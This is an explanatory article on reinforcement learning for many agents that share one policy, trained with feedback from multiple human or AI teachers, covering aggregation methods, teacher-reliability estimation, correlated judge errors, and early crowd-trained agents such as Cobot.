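# Training many agents that share one policy with feedback from many teachers

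## Several teachers, several agents and one policy

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. An agent, which may be a robot, a simulated character or a running copy of a chat assistant, observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions based on what it observes. The policy is now usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters to make actions that led to high rewards more likely.

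For many tasks nobody knows how to write the reward as a formula, so developers ask people or other AI models to judge the behaviour. Each person or model that does this is a teacher. The simplest arrangement has one teacher and one agent, but organisations that deploy robots or chat assistants have many of each, and often every agent runs the same policy. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots pooled their experience to update one policy, which then went back to the whole fleet. Human operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure. On a phone-packaging task the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured on two robots that had contributed no training data. In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 two-armed robots sharing one policy reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea.

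M is the number of teachers and N is the number of agents. The agents share a policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters θ. At time step t, agent i observes $o_{i,t}$ and takes action $a_{i,t}$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t})$. θ has no index i because every agent uses the same parameters. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Collaboration with Attention-Based Actor-Critic Policies*, Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora (2025) trained a simulated soccer team and explained that agents with a shared policy decide differently only because they observe different things. Real fleets can depart slightly from exact sharing, as in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, where individual robots could be running different versions of the policy during learning.

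### Approval, comparison and correction

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and sorted the feedback in them into types. Three of these types appear often in work with several teachers.

Approval or disapproval scores one piece of behaviour by itself, with a thumbs up, a "bad" button or a mark out of ten. The score can cover a single action or a whole attempt, and the longer the attempt, the harder it is to tell from a single score which action caused it. Feedback on single actions can also be hard to interpret. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues had 26 volunteers watch a game of Pac-Man and press "c" for a correct action or "b" for a bad one. On average the volunteers stayed silent 30% of the time, so the experimenters had to decide what silence meant. Telling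 some of the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence as approval made their feedback less useful. On one board the agent then averaged 371 points during training, compared with 413 when the volunteers had no instructions about silence and 354 with no teacher.

In a preference comparison, the teacher sees two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues dropped the usual assumption that the environment supplies a reward, and had a person compare short segments of behaviour instead. Users of chat assistants give this kind of feedback when the assistant offers two answers and asks which is better. A comparison is purely relative, so picking the better of two terrible answers gives no hint that both were terrible.

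In a correction, the teacher also supplies the better behaviour. With robots, this often means that an operator takes over by remote control and steers the robot out of trouble. The operator's actions then become training examples. Both robot fleets described above learned partly from such takeovers, though the 96-robot fleet did so only in its first stage. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change that turns a piece of behaviour into one the teacher prefers to the original. Under that definition, every correction contains a comparison, so a program that can learn from comparisons can also learn something from corrections.

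### How feedback changes the policy

Policy-gradient methods are the family of algorithms in which the path from feedback to changed behaviour is easiest to follow. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces their update to a product of two factors:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

The factor with the ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters makes the action $a_t$ more likely. The factor $\Psi_t$ is a score for how well things went. A positive score moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative score moves them the opposite way, making the action less likely.

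Now let N agents run the policy. The probability of everything that happens in an episode is a long product of the chance of the starting situation, the chance of each action by each agent, and the chance of each response by the world. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and θ appears only in the terms for the actions. The update therefore has one term for every agent at every time step, as Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora write it:

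$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})\,\bigl(G_{i,t}-b(o_{i,t})\bigr)\right]$$

Here J is the expected total reward, 𝔼 is an average over episodes of T steps, and $G_{i,t}$ is the reward that agent i collects from step t onwards. The baseline b is typically an estimate of the reward expected after that observation. Subtracting it makes single updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

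If a teacher marks down agent 2 alone, only agent 2's terms in the sum change. But the sum updates θ, and all N agents use the new θ to choose their next actions. The same holds for the robot fleets above, which use more elaborate algorithms but also share a single set of parameters.

Comparisons need an extra step, because a statement that A is better than B is not yet a reward. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry formula, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) traces to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. If A has reward $r_A$ and B has reward $r_B$, the probability that a teacher prefers A is

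$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to every reward would not change it. Developers collect many comparisons and use this formula to fit a second neural network, the reward model, so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then train the policy on those scores.

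When several teachers give feedback, the fitted score doesn't show whether they disagreed or were unsure. Suppose that two of three teachers prefer A and the third prefers B. The best fit gives A a lead of 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of two thirds. A single teacher who picked A two times out of three would produce the same number, because the formula treats each choice as a noisy reading of one underlying reward.

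### Three supervisors and four robots

Four robots carry boxes across a warehouse floor, all running the same policy. A shift manager, a safety officer and a maintenance technician watch them on a screen. Within one minute, each robot reaches a crossing with a person nearby. Robot 2 stops, and the other three drive on. Because Robot 2 is blocking the main aisle, a batch of orders goes out late. The shift manager presses "bad", while the other two supervisors press nothing.

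This is the standard of the manager, who cares about late orders. The safety officer may have been pleased to see a robot stop near a person. If the officer says nothing, the manager's "bad" can teach the robots to stop less or to stop more, depending on how the training program reads silence. The rule that Cederborg and colleagues used for their Pac-Man teachers starts from a 50% chance that any given action was good, and assumes that each press is right 70% of the time. If the program ignores silence, one "bad" lowers the chance that stopping was good to 30%. If it reads silence as approval and trusts all three supervisors equally, it counts two approvals and one complaint, which raises the chance to 70%. The rule also assumes that stopping either was or wasn't a good action, but the manager and the safety officer may each be right by their own standard.

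The teacher's "bad" rated the whole minute and didn't identify a robot. We can see why this matters using a policy with a single parameter θ, where a robot stops at a crossing with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At θ = 0, a robot stops half the time, and the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for stopping and −0.5 for driving on. We count "bad" as a reward of −1 and use a learning rate of 1.

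| Who receives the −1 | Change in θ | Chance of stopping afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 2 only | −0.5 | 38% |
| All four robots | −0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = +1.0 | 73% |

Blaming the whole team has made the robots more likely to stop, which is what annoyed the manager, because three of the four were driving on at the time. Over many such minutes, this error averages out if the other three robots' choices don't affect the delay. Those robots will have stopped about as often as not in the minutes that end in a "bad", so their terms will cancel and robot 2's term will remain. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, find the same pattern in teams of language models. Giving every agent the team's reward produces updates in the right direction on average, but each agent's update also includes noise from all the others. Their agents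 had separate parameters, whereas with one shared policy all of that noise enters the same θ.

Because the robots share one policy, all four will stop at only 38% of such crossings on the next shift, even if the blame goes to robot 2 alone. That includes robot 4, which the manager was not thinking about. Its usual crossing is beside the packing tables, where it should stop because people walk about all day. A policy with more parameters could learn to stop near the packing tables and drive on elsewhere, since the two places look different in the robots' camera images. But it would need feedback about both places, and the only feedback so far is one press about the main aisle.

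### Teams, fleets and personal agents

The press in the warehouse was hard to trace because the robots got in each other's way. The same difficulty arises in any group of agents that interact, such as a soccer team or a swarm of simple robots building something together. One agent's action changes the others' rewards, so the score for that action should include its effect on them. Training programs often ensure this by giving every agent the whole group's reward.

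Other agents work in parallel. Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023) distinguishes a swarm, whose robots coordinate towards a common objective in a shared environment, from a fleet, whose robots run a shared policy in separate environments, such as different bins on an assembly line. Copies of a chat assistant resemble a fleet. A thumbs down applies to one conversation, and a "failure" label in *Learning from Fleet Experience* applies to one robot's attempt, so it is clear which agent the feedback is about. The feedback still changes the policy that all the agents share. When a robot in that fleet failed, the training program searched all the robots' successful attempts for moments that resembled the run-up to the failure, and made the policy imitate those moments more often. The distinction between a swarm and a fleet isn't always clear, since driverless cars from one company make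 separate trips but still meet each other at junctions.

Both arrangements differ from one in which each person has their own agent. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study that case in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road on behalf of a passenger. They distinguish control problems, where a car does not do what its passenger wants, from cooperation problems, where both cars follow their passengers' wishes and end up in the same traffic jam. They assume that people and agents match one to one, and leave other cases to future work. Under that assumption, each passenger can correct their own car to suit their taste in scenery without changing the other car. If the cars shared a policy, one passenger's correction would change both.

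### Three questions about a shared policy

Agents with separate policies could each follow a different teacher, but N agents that share one θ need a single training signal, so the developer has to combine feedback from teachers who disagree. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a similar problem, in which one robot acts for many people whose interests may differ widely. It points out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to such a robot, and that people may act strategically, which makes their real preferences harder to learn.

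When a group of agents receives praise or blame, a longer list of rewards is not enough to identify which agents earned it. Ben-Gal and Tong construct two systems with identical agents and identical patterns of reward. A particular agent's actions affect the reward in one system but not in the other. Telling the two systems apart requires a record of what each agent did alongside each reward.

*Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) found that sharing all parameters can speed up learning or harm it, depending on the environment. The two cars show how it can do harm. Each car scores 6 for taking the motorway or 2 for taking the beachfront, but if both take the same road, each loses 3 points on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. If they split up, they average 4. Two cars with one policy and identical observations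 cannot reliably split up. The best they can do is to each pick the motorway independently at random 80% of the time, for an average of 3.2. A common remedy is to add a label identifying the agent to its observations. *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) proves that a shared policy can reach the optimum with such labels. For the cars, this means that number 1 takes the motorway and number 2 takes the beachfront.

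## Estimating how reliable each teacher is, from 1979 on

A vote count gives every teacher equal weight. If two experts say "bad" and three beginners say "good", the beginners win, and that one vote doesn't show who the experts are. A long record of votes is more informative, because a careless teacher disagrees with the others more often than a careful one does.

### Error rates without an answer key

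Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates from patient records when several clinicians may answer the same question differently and nobody learns the true answer. In their data, five anaesthetists rated 45 patients from a standard form, and one of them rated every form three times, several weeks apart.

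Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, give a modern statement of the model. Every item has a true answer k that nobody sees, and $q_k$ is the share of items whose true answer is k. When the true answer is k, teacher m gives the answer l with probability $e_m(k,l)$. A teacher who often passes bad work but never fails good work therefore has two different error rates. If $y_{x,m}$ is teacher m's label for item x, the probability of the whole table of labels is

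$$P(\text{labels})=\prod_{x}\,\sum_{k}\, q_k\prod_{m=1}^{M} e_m(k,\,y_{x,m})$$

The sum covers every possible true answer. The product over teachers assumes that, given the true answer, teachers make mistakes independently of one another. This assumption is very important later.

The task is to find the error rates that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. We know neither the error rates nor the true answers, so the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess at the answers. It estimates the error rates by counting each teacher's errors against those answers, uses the error rates to work out the likely answers, and repeats the two steps.

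Suppose five teachers label six clips of a robot's behaviour.

| Clip | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | good | bad | good | good | good |
| 2 | good | good | good | bad | good | good |
| 3 | good | good | good | good | bad | good |
| 4 | bad | bad | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| 5 | bad | bad | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| 6 | bad | bad | good | good | good | good |

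To keep the arithmetic short, we give each teacher one accuracy for both good and bad clips, and assume before seeing any labels that a clip is equally likely to be good or bad. The full method estimates each teacher's accuracy on good clips and on bad clips separately, as well as the proportion of clips that are good.

The first estimate of the probability that a clip is good is the share of teachers who labelled it good, which is 0.8 for clip 1 and 0.6 for clip 6. A teacher's estimated accuracy is then the average probability that their labels were right. For A this is the average of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 1, 1 and 0.4, which is 0.80. For C it is the average of 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 1, 1 and 0.6, which is 0.73. B has the same estimated accuracy as A, and D and E have the same as C.

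Next we recompute the answers using these accuracies. A teacher who is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds of their answer by 0.80/0.20 = 4, and one who is right 73% of the time multiplies them by 2.75. On clip 6, three teachers with 73% accuracy say "good" and two with 80% accuracy say "bad", so the odds that it is good are 2.75³/4² = 1.3, a probability of 57%. We then re-estimate the accuracies from the new answers, and so on.

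| Round | Accuracy of A and B | Accuracy of C, D and E | Chance that clip 6 is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 73% | 57% |
| 2 | 89% | 76% | 30% |
| 3 | 95% | 72% | 5% |
| Limit | 100% | 67% | 0% |

By the second round, the estimated label for clip 6 has changed to "bad", against the majority. A and B have more influence because they agreed with the majority on the other five clips, while C, D and E each disagreed with it once.

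Six clips are too few to show that any teacher is infallible. Pullin and colleagues' software guards against such conclusions by giving each teacher roughly eight imaginary ratings for each true answer at the start, 60% of them correct. Another solution, in which A and B are always wrong and every verdict is reversed, fits these labels equally well. Starting from the share of votes steers the algorithm away from that solution, but this only works if most teachers are right more often than not.

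### Adding a classifier

Dawid and Skene's method uses only the labels, not the patient or clip being labelled. In *Learning From Crowds* (2010), Raykar, Yu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise cancer in medical images, in the same loop that estimated the radiologists' error rates. In each round, the classifier's prediction for an image replaces the overall share $q_k$, and the revised answers then become the classifier's training data. An image that resembles many malignant ones therefore counts as probably malignant before its own labels are considered.

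Their formulas also show how much weight each expert gets. Let α be the chance that a radiologist recognises a malignant case and β the chance that the radiologist clears a benign one. Switching that radiologist's label from benign to malignant raises the log-odds of cancer by

$$\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}+\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

In their first test, the best of five simulated radiologists had α = 0.90 and β = 0.95, which gives a weight of 5.1. The three novices, who were right between 55% and 65% of the time, have a combined weight of only 2.3.

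The test used 2,115 mammogram regions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. Raykar and colleagues scored the classifiers by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a malignant case gets a higher score than a benign one. Training on majority labels gave 0.882, the joint method gave 0.913, and training on the biopsy results gave 0.915. In a separate comparison, estimating the answers before training the classifier gave 0.884, and doing both together gave 0.905.

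The simulated radiologists' errors fit the model's assumptions exactly, which favours the joint method. When four real radiologists labelled 75 lesions in breast MRI scans, the method again produced a better classifier than majority voting (0.879 against 0.828), but its estimates of the true answers were hardly better (0.944 against 0.937). Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent, since almost every radiologist recognises an advanced cancer.

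### Reliability in reinforcement learning

In 2013 Griffith and colleagues brought the same odds calculation into reinforcement learning with an algorithm called Advise. Cederborg and colleagues' rule for reading Pac-Man teachers is an instance of it. A teacher who is right with probability C multiplies the odds that an action is good by C/(1−C) for each "good" and divides them by the same number for each "bad". With several teachers the factors multiply:

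$$\text{odds that the action is good}=\prod_{m=1}^{M}\left(\frac{C_m}{1-C_m}\right)^{\Delta_m}$$

Here $\Delta_m$ is the number of times teacher m said "good" about that action minus the number of times they said "bad". Suppose one teacher with C = 0.8 says "good" twice and another with C = 0.6 says "bad" three times. The first contributes a factor of 4² = 16 to the odds and the second a factor of 1/1.5³ = 0.296. The odds are therefore 4.7, so the action is good with probability 0.83, even though three of the five votes were "bad".

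Advise multiplies the probabilities from the feedback by those of the policy the agent has learned from the game's own score, rather than converting the feedback into a reward. If that policy favours the only other action by three to one, the combined odds for our action are 4.7/3 = 1.6, and the agent chooses it 61% of the time.

The formula treats each repeated press as independent evidence. If a teacher with C = 0.8 presses "good" ten times for one action, the formula puts the odds that the action is good at about a million to one, even if all ten presses come from one misunderstanding of the task. The formula also requires a value for C in advance, and the original algorithm handled only one teacher.

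Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended it to several teachers and estimated each one's C during training. They use EM again, with "this action is the best one here" as the hidden answer. The agent's own learned policy and the teacher's feedback together give a probability $P_1$ that the action is best. The new estimate of C is the expected share of the teacher's presses that were right:

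$$C=\frac{P_1\,h^{+}+(1-P_1)\,h^{-}}{h^{+}+h^{-}}$$

where $h^+$ and $h^-$ count the teacher's "right" and "wrong" presses for that action. With three "right" presses, one "wrong" press and $P_1$ = 0.9, the estimate is 0.7. The program then averages these estimates over the situations that the agent encounters.

Yamagata and colleagues tested this on a five-by-five Pac-Man board with eight simulated teachers, whose true C ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 and who gave feedback 20% of the time. All eight estimates converged to the true values. The agent earned more reward than either an agent that learned without teachers or one that assumed C = 0.8 for every teacher. In separate runs with one teacher, a teacher with C = 0.2 was about as useful as one with C = 0.8, because answers that are wrong 80% of the time are informative once the program reverses them. Feedback from a teacher with C = 0.5 multiplies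 the odds by 1, so it adds no information.

These results depend on the game's score, which lets the program check the teachers without relying on other teachers. The program can therefore identify a bad majority, which Dawid and Skene's procedure cannot do when started from the share of votes.

*MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) addresses the harder case in which the teachers' feedback is the only reward. Its system, Multi-Trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning, keeps a trust score for each teacher, starting at 0.5. After each decision, the score rises for teachers who agreed with the outcome and falls for the others. Scores change more when the outcome is decisive and hardly at all when it is narrow. The system assumes that more than half of the teachers do better than chance.

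Three ways of combining votes can disagree even when they use the same trust scores. For example, a teacher with a score of 0.8 might say "good" while two teachers with scores of 0.6 say "bad".

| Method | Calculation | Support for "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Weighted vote | 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6) | 40% |
| Bayesian | odds of 4/(1.5 × 1.5) = 1.8 | 64% |

The Bayesian method makes the best use of accurate trust scores, but early in training the scores are little more than guesses. Guo and colleagues therefore mix the weighted vote with the Bayesian result, giving the Bayesian result more weight as evidence about the teachers accumulates.

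They compared the four methods on 1,000 yes-or-no questions with 50 simulated teachers, each of whom answered about a tenth of the questions. The mixture was the most accurate in almost every setting, and its lead over both kinds of voting grew as the teachers differed more in reliability. The voting methods did slightly better only when all the teachers were equally reliable and were right less than 75% of the time. When the teachers were equally reliable, any differences between their trust scores were just noise. In a second test, five simulated teachers trained an agent to cross a grid with cliffs, and the system asked again about actions on which its verdict was uncertain. With teachers who were right 70% of the time on average, the agent got about 90% of the way to the best solution, compared with about 70% for an agent with one teacher.

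In both the Pac-Man and cliff experiments, the teachers were programs that made mistakes at random and independently of one another, so the experiments show that the arithmetic works when its assumptions hold.

### Teachers who make the same mistakes

AI models now do much of the judging, and developers often use a panel of them in the hope that their errors will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people.

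A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

On the main dataset ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of this kind cannot raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02% for independent judges.

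Dawid and Skene's procedure did slightly worse here, at 70.7%, though it beat majority voting by 0.8 points on another dataset. The six-clip example shows how it can fail. The algorithm rated A and B as completely reliable because they always agreed. If A and B had been two copies of one model, making the same mistakes, the table of labels would have been the same, and the algorithm would have chosen the same label for clip 6.

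Choosing models from different companies doesn't make their errors much less correlated. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from Google and the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Across the hundreds of models in that study, the more accurate ones tended to share more of their errors.

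The same pattern appears in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had panels choose the better of two responses, the kind of judgment used to train reward models. A panel of ten judges, made from five small open-weight models each prompted in two ways, was worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 92% on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

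The frontier models were still the better panel. On the same 400 pairs, the majority vote of the three frontier models was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten small-model judges, counting ties as errors. The effective number describes how much the judges' agreement adds to a single judge's verdict, and a single frontier model is already quite accurate. The low number matters most when a developer treats a unanimous verdict as almost certainly right.

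A majority vote is sometimes less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote didn't always select it because the models that were wrong about a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

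A small set of items with known answers is the most practical remedy. It shows which model is best and reveals shared errors that can't be detected from the labels alone. Hossain and colleagues used such sets to choose between majority voting and rules that discount agreement among judges with similar errors. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, their program chose plain majority voting every time. Kohli found that weighting judges by their measured accuracy added at most 0.2 points. Once the panel is fixed, better weighting seems to improve results little, so developers would do better to look for teachers who make different errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of small models was only 0.07. Adding people may also help. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between four and six independent ones, although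 the comparison favours people because the answer key was itself a human majority.

### Questions without a right answer

Pullin and colleagues aim to recover the true answer for each item only to the extent that it has one. There is a true answer to whether a suspicious lesion is cancer, but there may not be one to whether a robot was right to stop at the warehouse crossing.

Suppose the safety officer approves every time a robot stops and objects every time one drives on, while the shift manager and the technician do the reverse. The simplified EM procedure estimates the officer's accuracy at 33% in the first round, 11% in the second and 0.2% in the third. By then the program treats the officer as reliably wrong, so each of the officer's objections counts as further evidence that driving on was right. All three supervisors are honest and consistent, but they disagree because they have different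 values, and the model can represent that disagreement only as error.

A teacher may also have no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had judged the same thing more than once. One annotator scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated the harm of two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, and gave one 100 and the other 0. Across three pairs of prompts, each pair asking for the same thing in different words, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

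Ghafouri and colleagues found that such inconsistency goes with lower harm ratings, so it does not average out over many annotators as random error would. They split the annotators of a harm-rating dataset at the median of an inconsistency score, and the less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on the 100-point scale. A pooled average is therefore more lenient than the consistent annotators' ratings.

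They then simulated a small labelling project by drawing five annotators per prompt and taking the majority. They report that filtering out the less consistent annotators reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the consistent half voted and on 11 when only the inconsistent half did. The 18.6% appears to combine both counts, in which case filtering alone reversed about 11%. Some of those reversals would happen with any random half of the annotators, because the verdict on prompts near the cut-off depends on who votes.

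The inconsistency score also has a weakness. It measures how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, relative to how much they vary overall. Someone who thinks one privacy question is harmless and another is dangerous will score as inconsistent without having contradicted themselves. That could explain part of the link with leniency, so the data don't establish that the stricter annotators were better judges. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

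Their simplest recommendation, which doesn't depend on that score, is to show each annotator 5–8% of the items a second time, after at least 20 others, and compare the two answers. On a labelling job that costs $5,000, a 5% repeat rate would add about $250. The check compares teachers only with themselves, so it doesn't penalise anyone for being in the minority, and the safety officer would pass it easily. It would not catch a teacher who misreads the instructions the same way every time, or one who misreports on purpose and remembers the earlier answer.

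## Online crowds that trained a chat agent and simulated robots, from 2000 on

Two research groups put learning agents in public online spaces and let anyone who turned up train them, one for five months in 2000 and the other for more than nine months in 2019 and 2020. Unlike paid annotators, who label whatever the project sends, strangers on the internet give feedback when they feel like it, and many of them soon lose interest.

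### Cobot in LambdaMOO

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world that opened in 1990. Its users built it as a mansion full of rooms, where they talk and type verbs such as "hug" or "comfort" to act on each other. Cobot was a program that logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with five to twenty people. At first it only responded to what people did. From 10 May 2000, it also acted unprompted and learned from users' reactions, as Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe in *Cobot*.

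Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, start a topic in one of four ways (two of them quoted the *Boston Globe*), comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users it had never seen interact. The other two actions started a "roll call", a local word game in which someone announces a sentiment and everyone who shares it joins in.

Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, and friendly or hostile verbs such as "hug" and "spank" counted as weaker feedback. The program attributed all feedback to Cobot's latest chosen action. But Cobot still replied when people spoke to it, and those replies didn't count as chosen actions, so a user's punishment for a silly reply was sometimes applied to an unrelated action, such as a roll call.

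The program described each situation separately for each user, with features such as how much that user was typing, how many of their regular companions were present, which kinds of verbs people had been using, which room Cobot was in and whether there had been a recent roll call. Each feature had one weight per action, and a positive weight made that action more likely. One extra feature was always on, so its weights recorded which actions the user liked regardless of the situation.

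### An equal vote for everyone present

Cobot was a single agent with many teachers, but each user's feedback changed only that user's own set of weights. Cobot then combined the preferences of whoever was in the room. Isbell and colleagues had three reasons for this design. Different people wanted different things, so Cobot had to account for who was present. A single policy would have needed about 250 extra features to indicate who was there, which would have made learning far too slow with fewer than 700 training examples a month. The researchers also expected a few users to give most of the feedback, and did not want those users to control Cobot when others were present.

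For the method of combining users, they refer to Shelton (2000), in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*. Shelton starts from the fact that one person's rewards are not comparable with another's. Someone who types "reward" twice as often should not get twice the control. Each teacher m who is present therefore gets a vote $v_m(a \mid o)$, which divides a total of 1 among the possible actions, and a weight $w_m(o)$, which divides another total of 1 among the situations. The policy is the weighted average:

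$$\pi(a\mid o)=\frac{\sum_m w_m(o)\,v_m(a\mid o)}{\sum_m w_m(o)}$$

Shelton's algorithm stores an estimate of what each teacher wants and recalculates the votes whenever someone arrives or leaves, because the vote that gets a teacher the result they want depends on the other teachers' votes. Suppose Ann wants only roll calls, while Ben wants roll calls half the time and silence the other half. If both vote for exactly what they want, Cobot makes roll calls 75% of the time. Ben gets the result he wants only if his whole vote goes to silence. But if Ann then leaves and the program keeps Ben's vote, Cobot never speaks. To set the votes, the algorithm looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of votes in which no teacher could get a better result by changing only their own.

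Simpler methods can fail badly. In one of Shelton's simulations, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a one-way door at each end, and each door leads back to the middle. One teacher rewards it for passing through the left door and the other for passing through the right. If the program adds the two rewards together, circling through the left door forever is as good as any other plan, so the agent may never use the right door. If it averages the two teachers' ideal policies, the agent is equally likely to step left or right at every point, so it spends most of its time near the middle. With the equilibrium votes, both teachers put most of their weight on the middle of the corridor, so the agent picks a direction at random there and then goes quickly through the door on that side.

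### What Cobot learned and why its rewards fell

In five months Cobot took 63,123 actions of its own choosing. About 5% of them received feedback, for a total of 3,171 feedback events. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 gave it 20 times or fewer and 15 gave it 50 times or more. One user, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, gave it 594 times.

Cobot learned almost nothing for most users, and its policies for them stayed close to an even mixture of the nine actions. For User M, it learned to make roll calls with probability 0.99. User S, with only 69 events, got social commentary 38% of the time, compared with 11% under an even mixture. In the Living Room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards User M's preferences when M was there and back when M left.

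A few users had preferences that depended on the situation. User O disliked roll calls mainly after several others, and User C's preferences changed when everyone was making roll calls. User P followed Cobot to its home, where it was usually alone, and trained it there, apparently with different preferences than in the Living Room.

Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, although a rising average is the usual sign of success in reinforcement learning. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues suggest two causes in their fuller account, *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (2006). Users valued novelty, so an action that amused them in May could annoy them by September. Users also stopped giving feedback once Cobot did what they wanted. Users M and S both gave less feedback over time, although Cobot had learned their preferences and acted on them. They may also have grown bored with training, which would reduce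 rewards and punishments in the same way.

If a program scores silence as zero, an action that people like but no longer bother to reward will seem to get worse, and training may move away from it. Treating silence as approval, as some of the Pac-Man teachers expected, would not have worked for Cobot either, because about 95% of its actions met with silence, and much of that came from people who had no strong opinion or were not paying attention.

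Cobot could have collected more feedback by acting more often, but LambdaMOO users had little patience for chatter from programs. Isbell and colleagues limited how often it could speak, and users could silence it temporarily.

### Robots on a video stream

Josh Bongard's group at the University of Vermont ran a series of trials on Twitch, a live video website where viewers can type in a chat window. The crowd both decided what the robots should do and judged how well they did it. *Robots can ground crowd-proposed symbols by forming theories of group mind* (Anetsberger and Bongard, 2016) reports the first trial, which ran for 22 days in late 2015 and had 424 participants. Every three minutes, the most popular suggestion in the chat became the command. Six randomly generated controllers then moved a simulated robot for 30 seconds each, and viewers typed whether it had obeyed.

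No learning took place during that trial. Afterwards, Anetsberger and Bongard took the most popular command, "jump", and trained small neural networks to predict the crowd's verdict from the robot's touch sensors. The networks predicted verdicts on new controllers better than they predicted the same verdicts in shuffled order. Robots that spent less time touching the ground got more approval, so the crowd had conveyed part of what jumping is without anyone writing a formula for it. The networks were in effect reward models, although nobody used them to train a policy.

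In the second trial the robots did change in response to votes. Mahoor, Felag and Bongard (2017), in *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language*, kept 50 robots with ten types of body, and 550 users gave them 17,229 votes in 31 days. The program repeatedly compared the records of two robots. If one was more obedient and better liked, and had been shown to users no more often, a randomly altered copy of it replaced the other.

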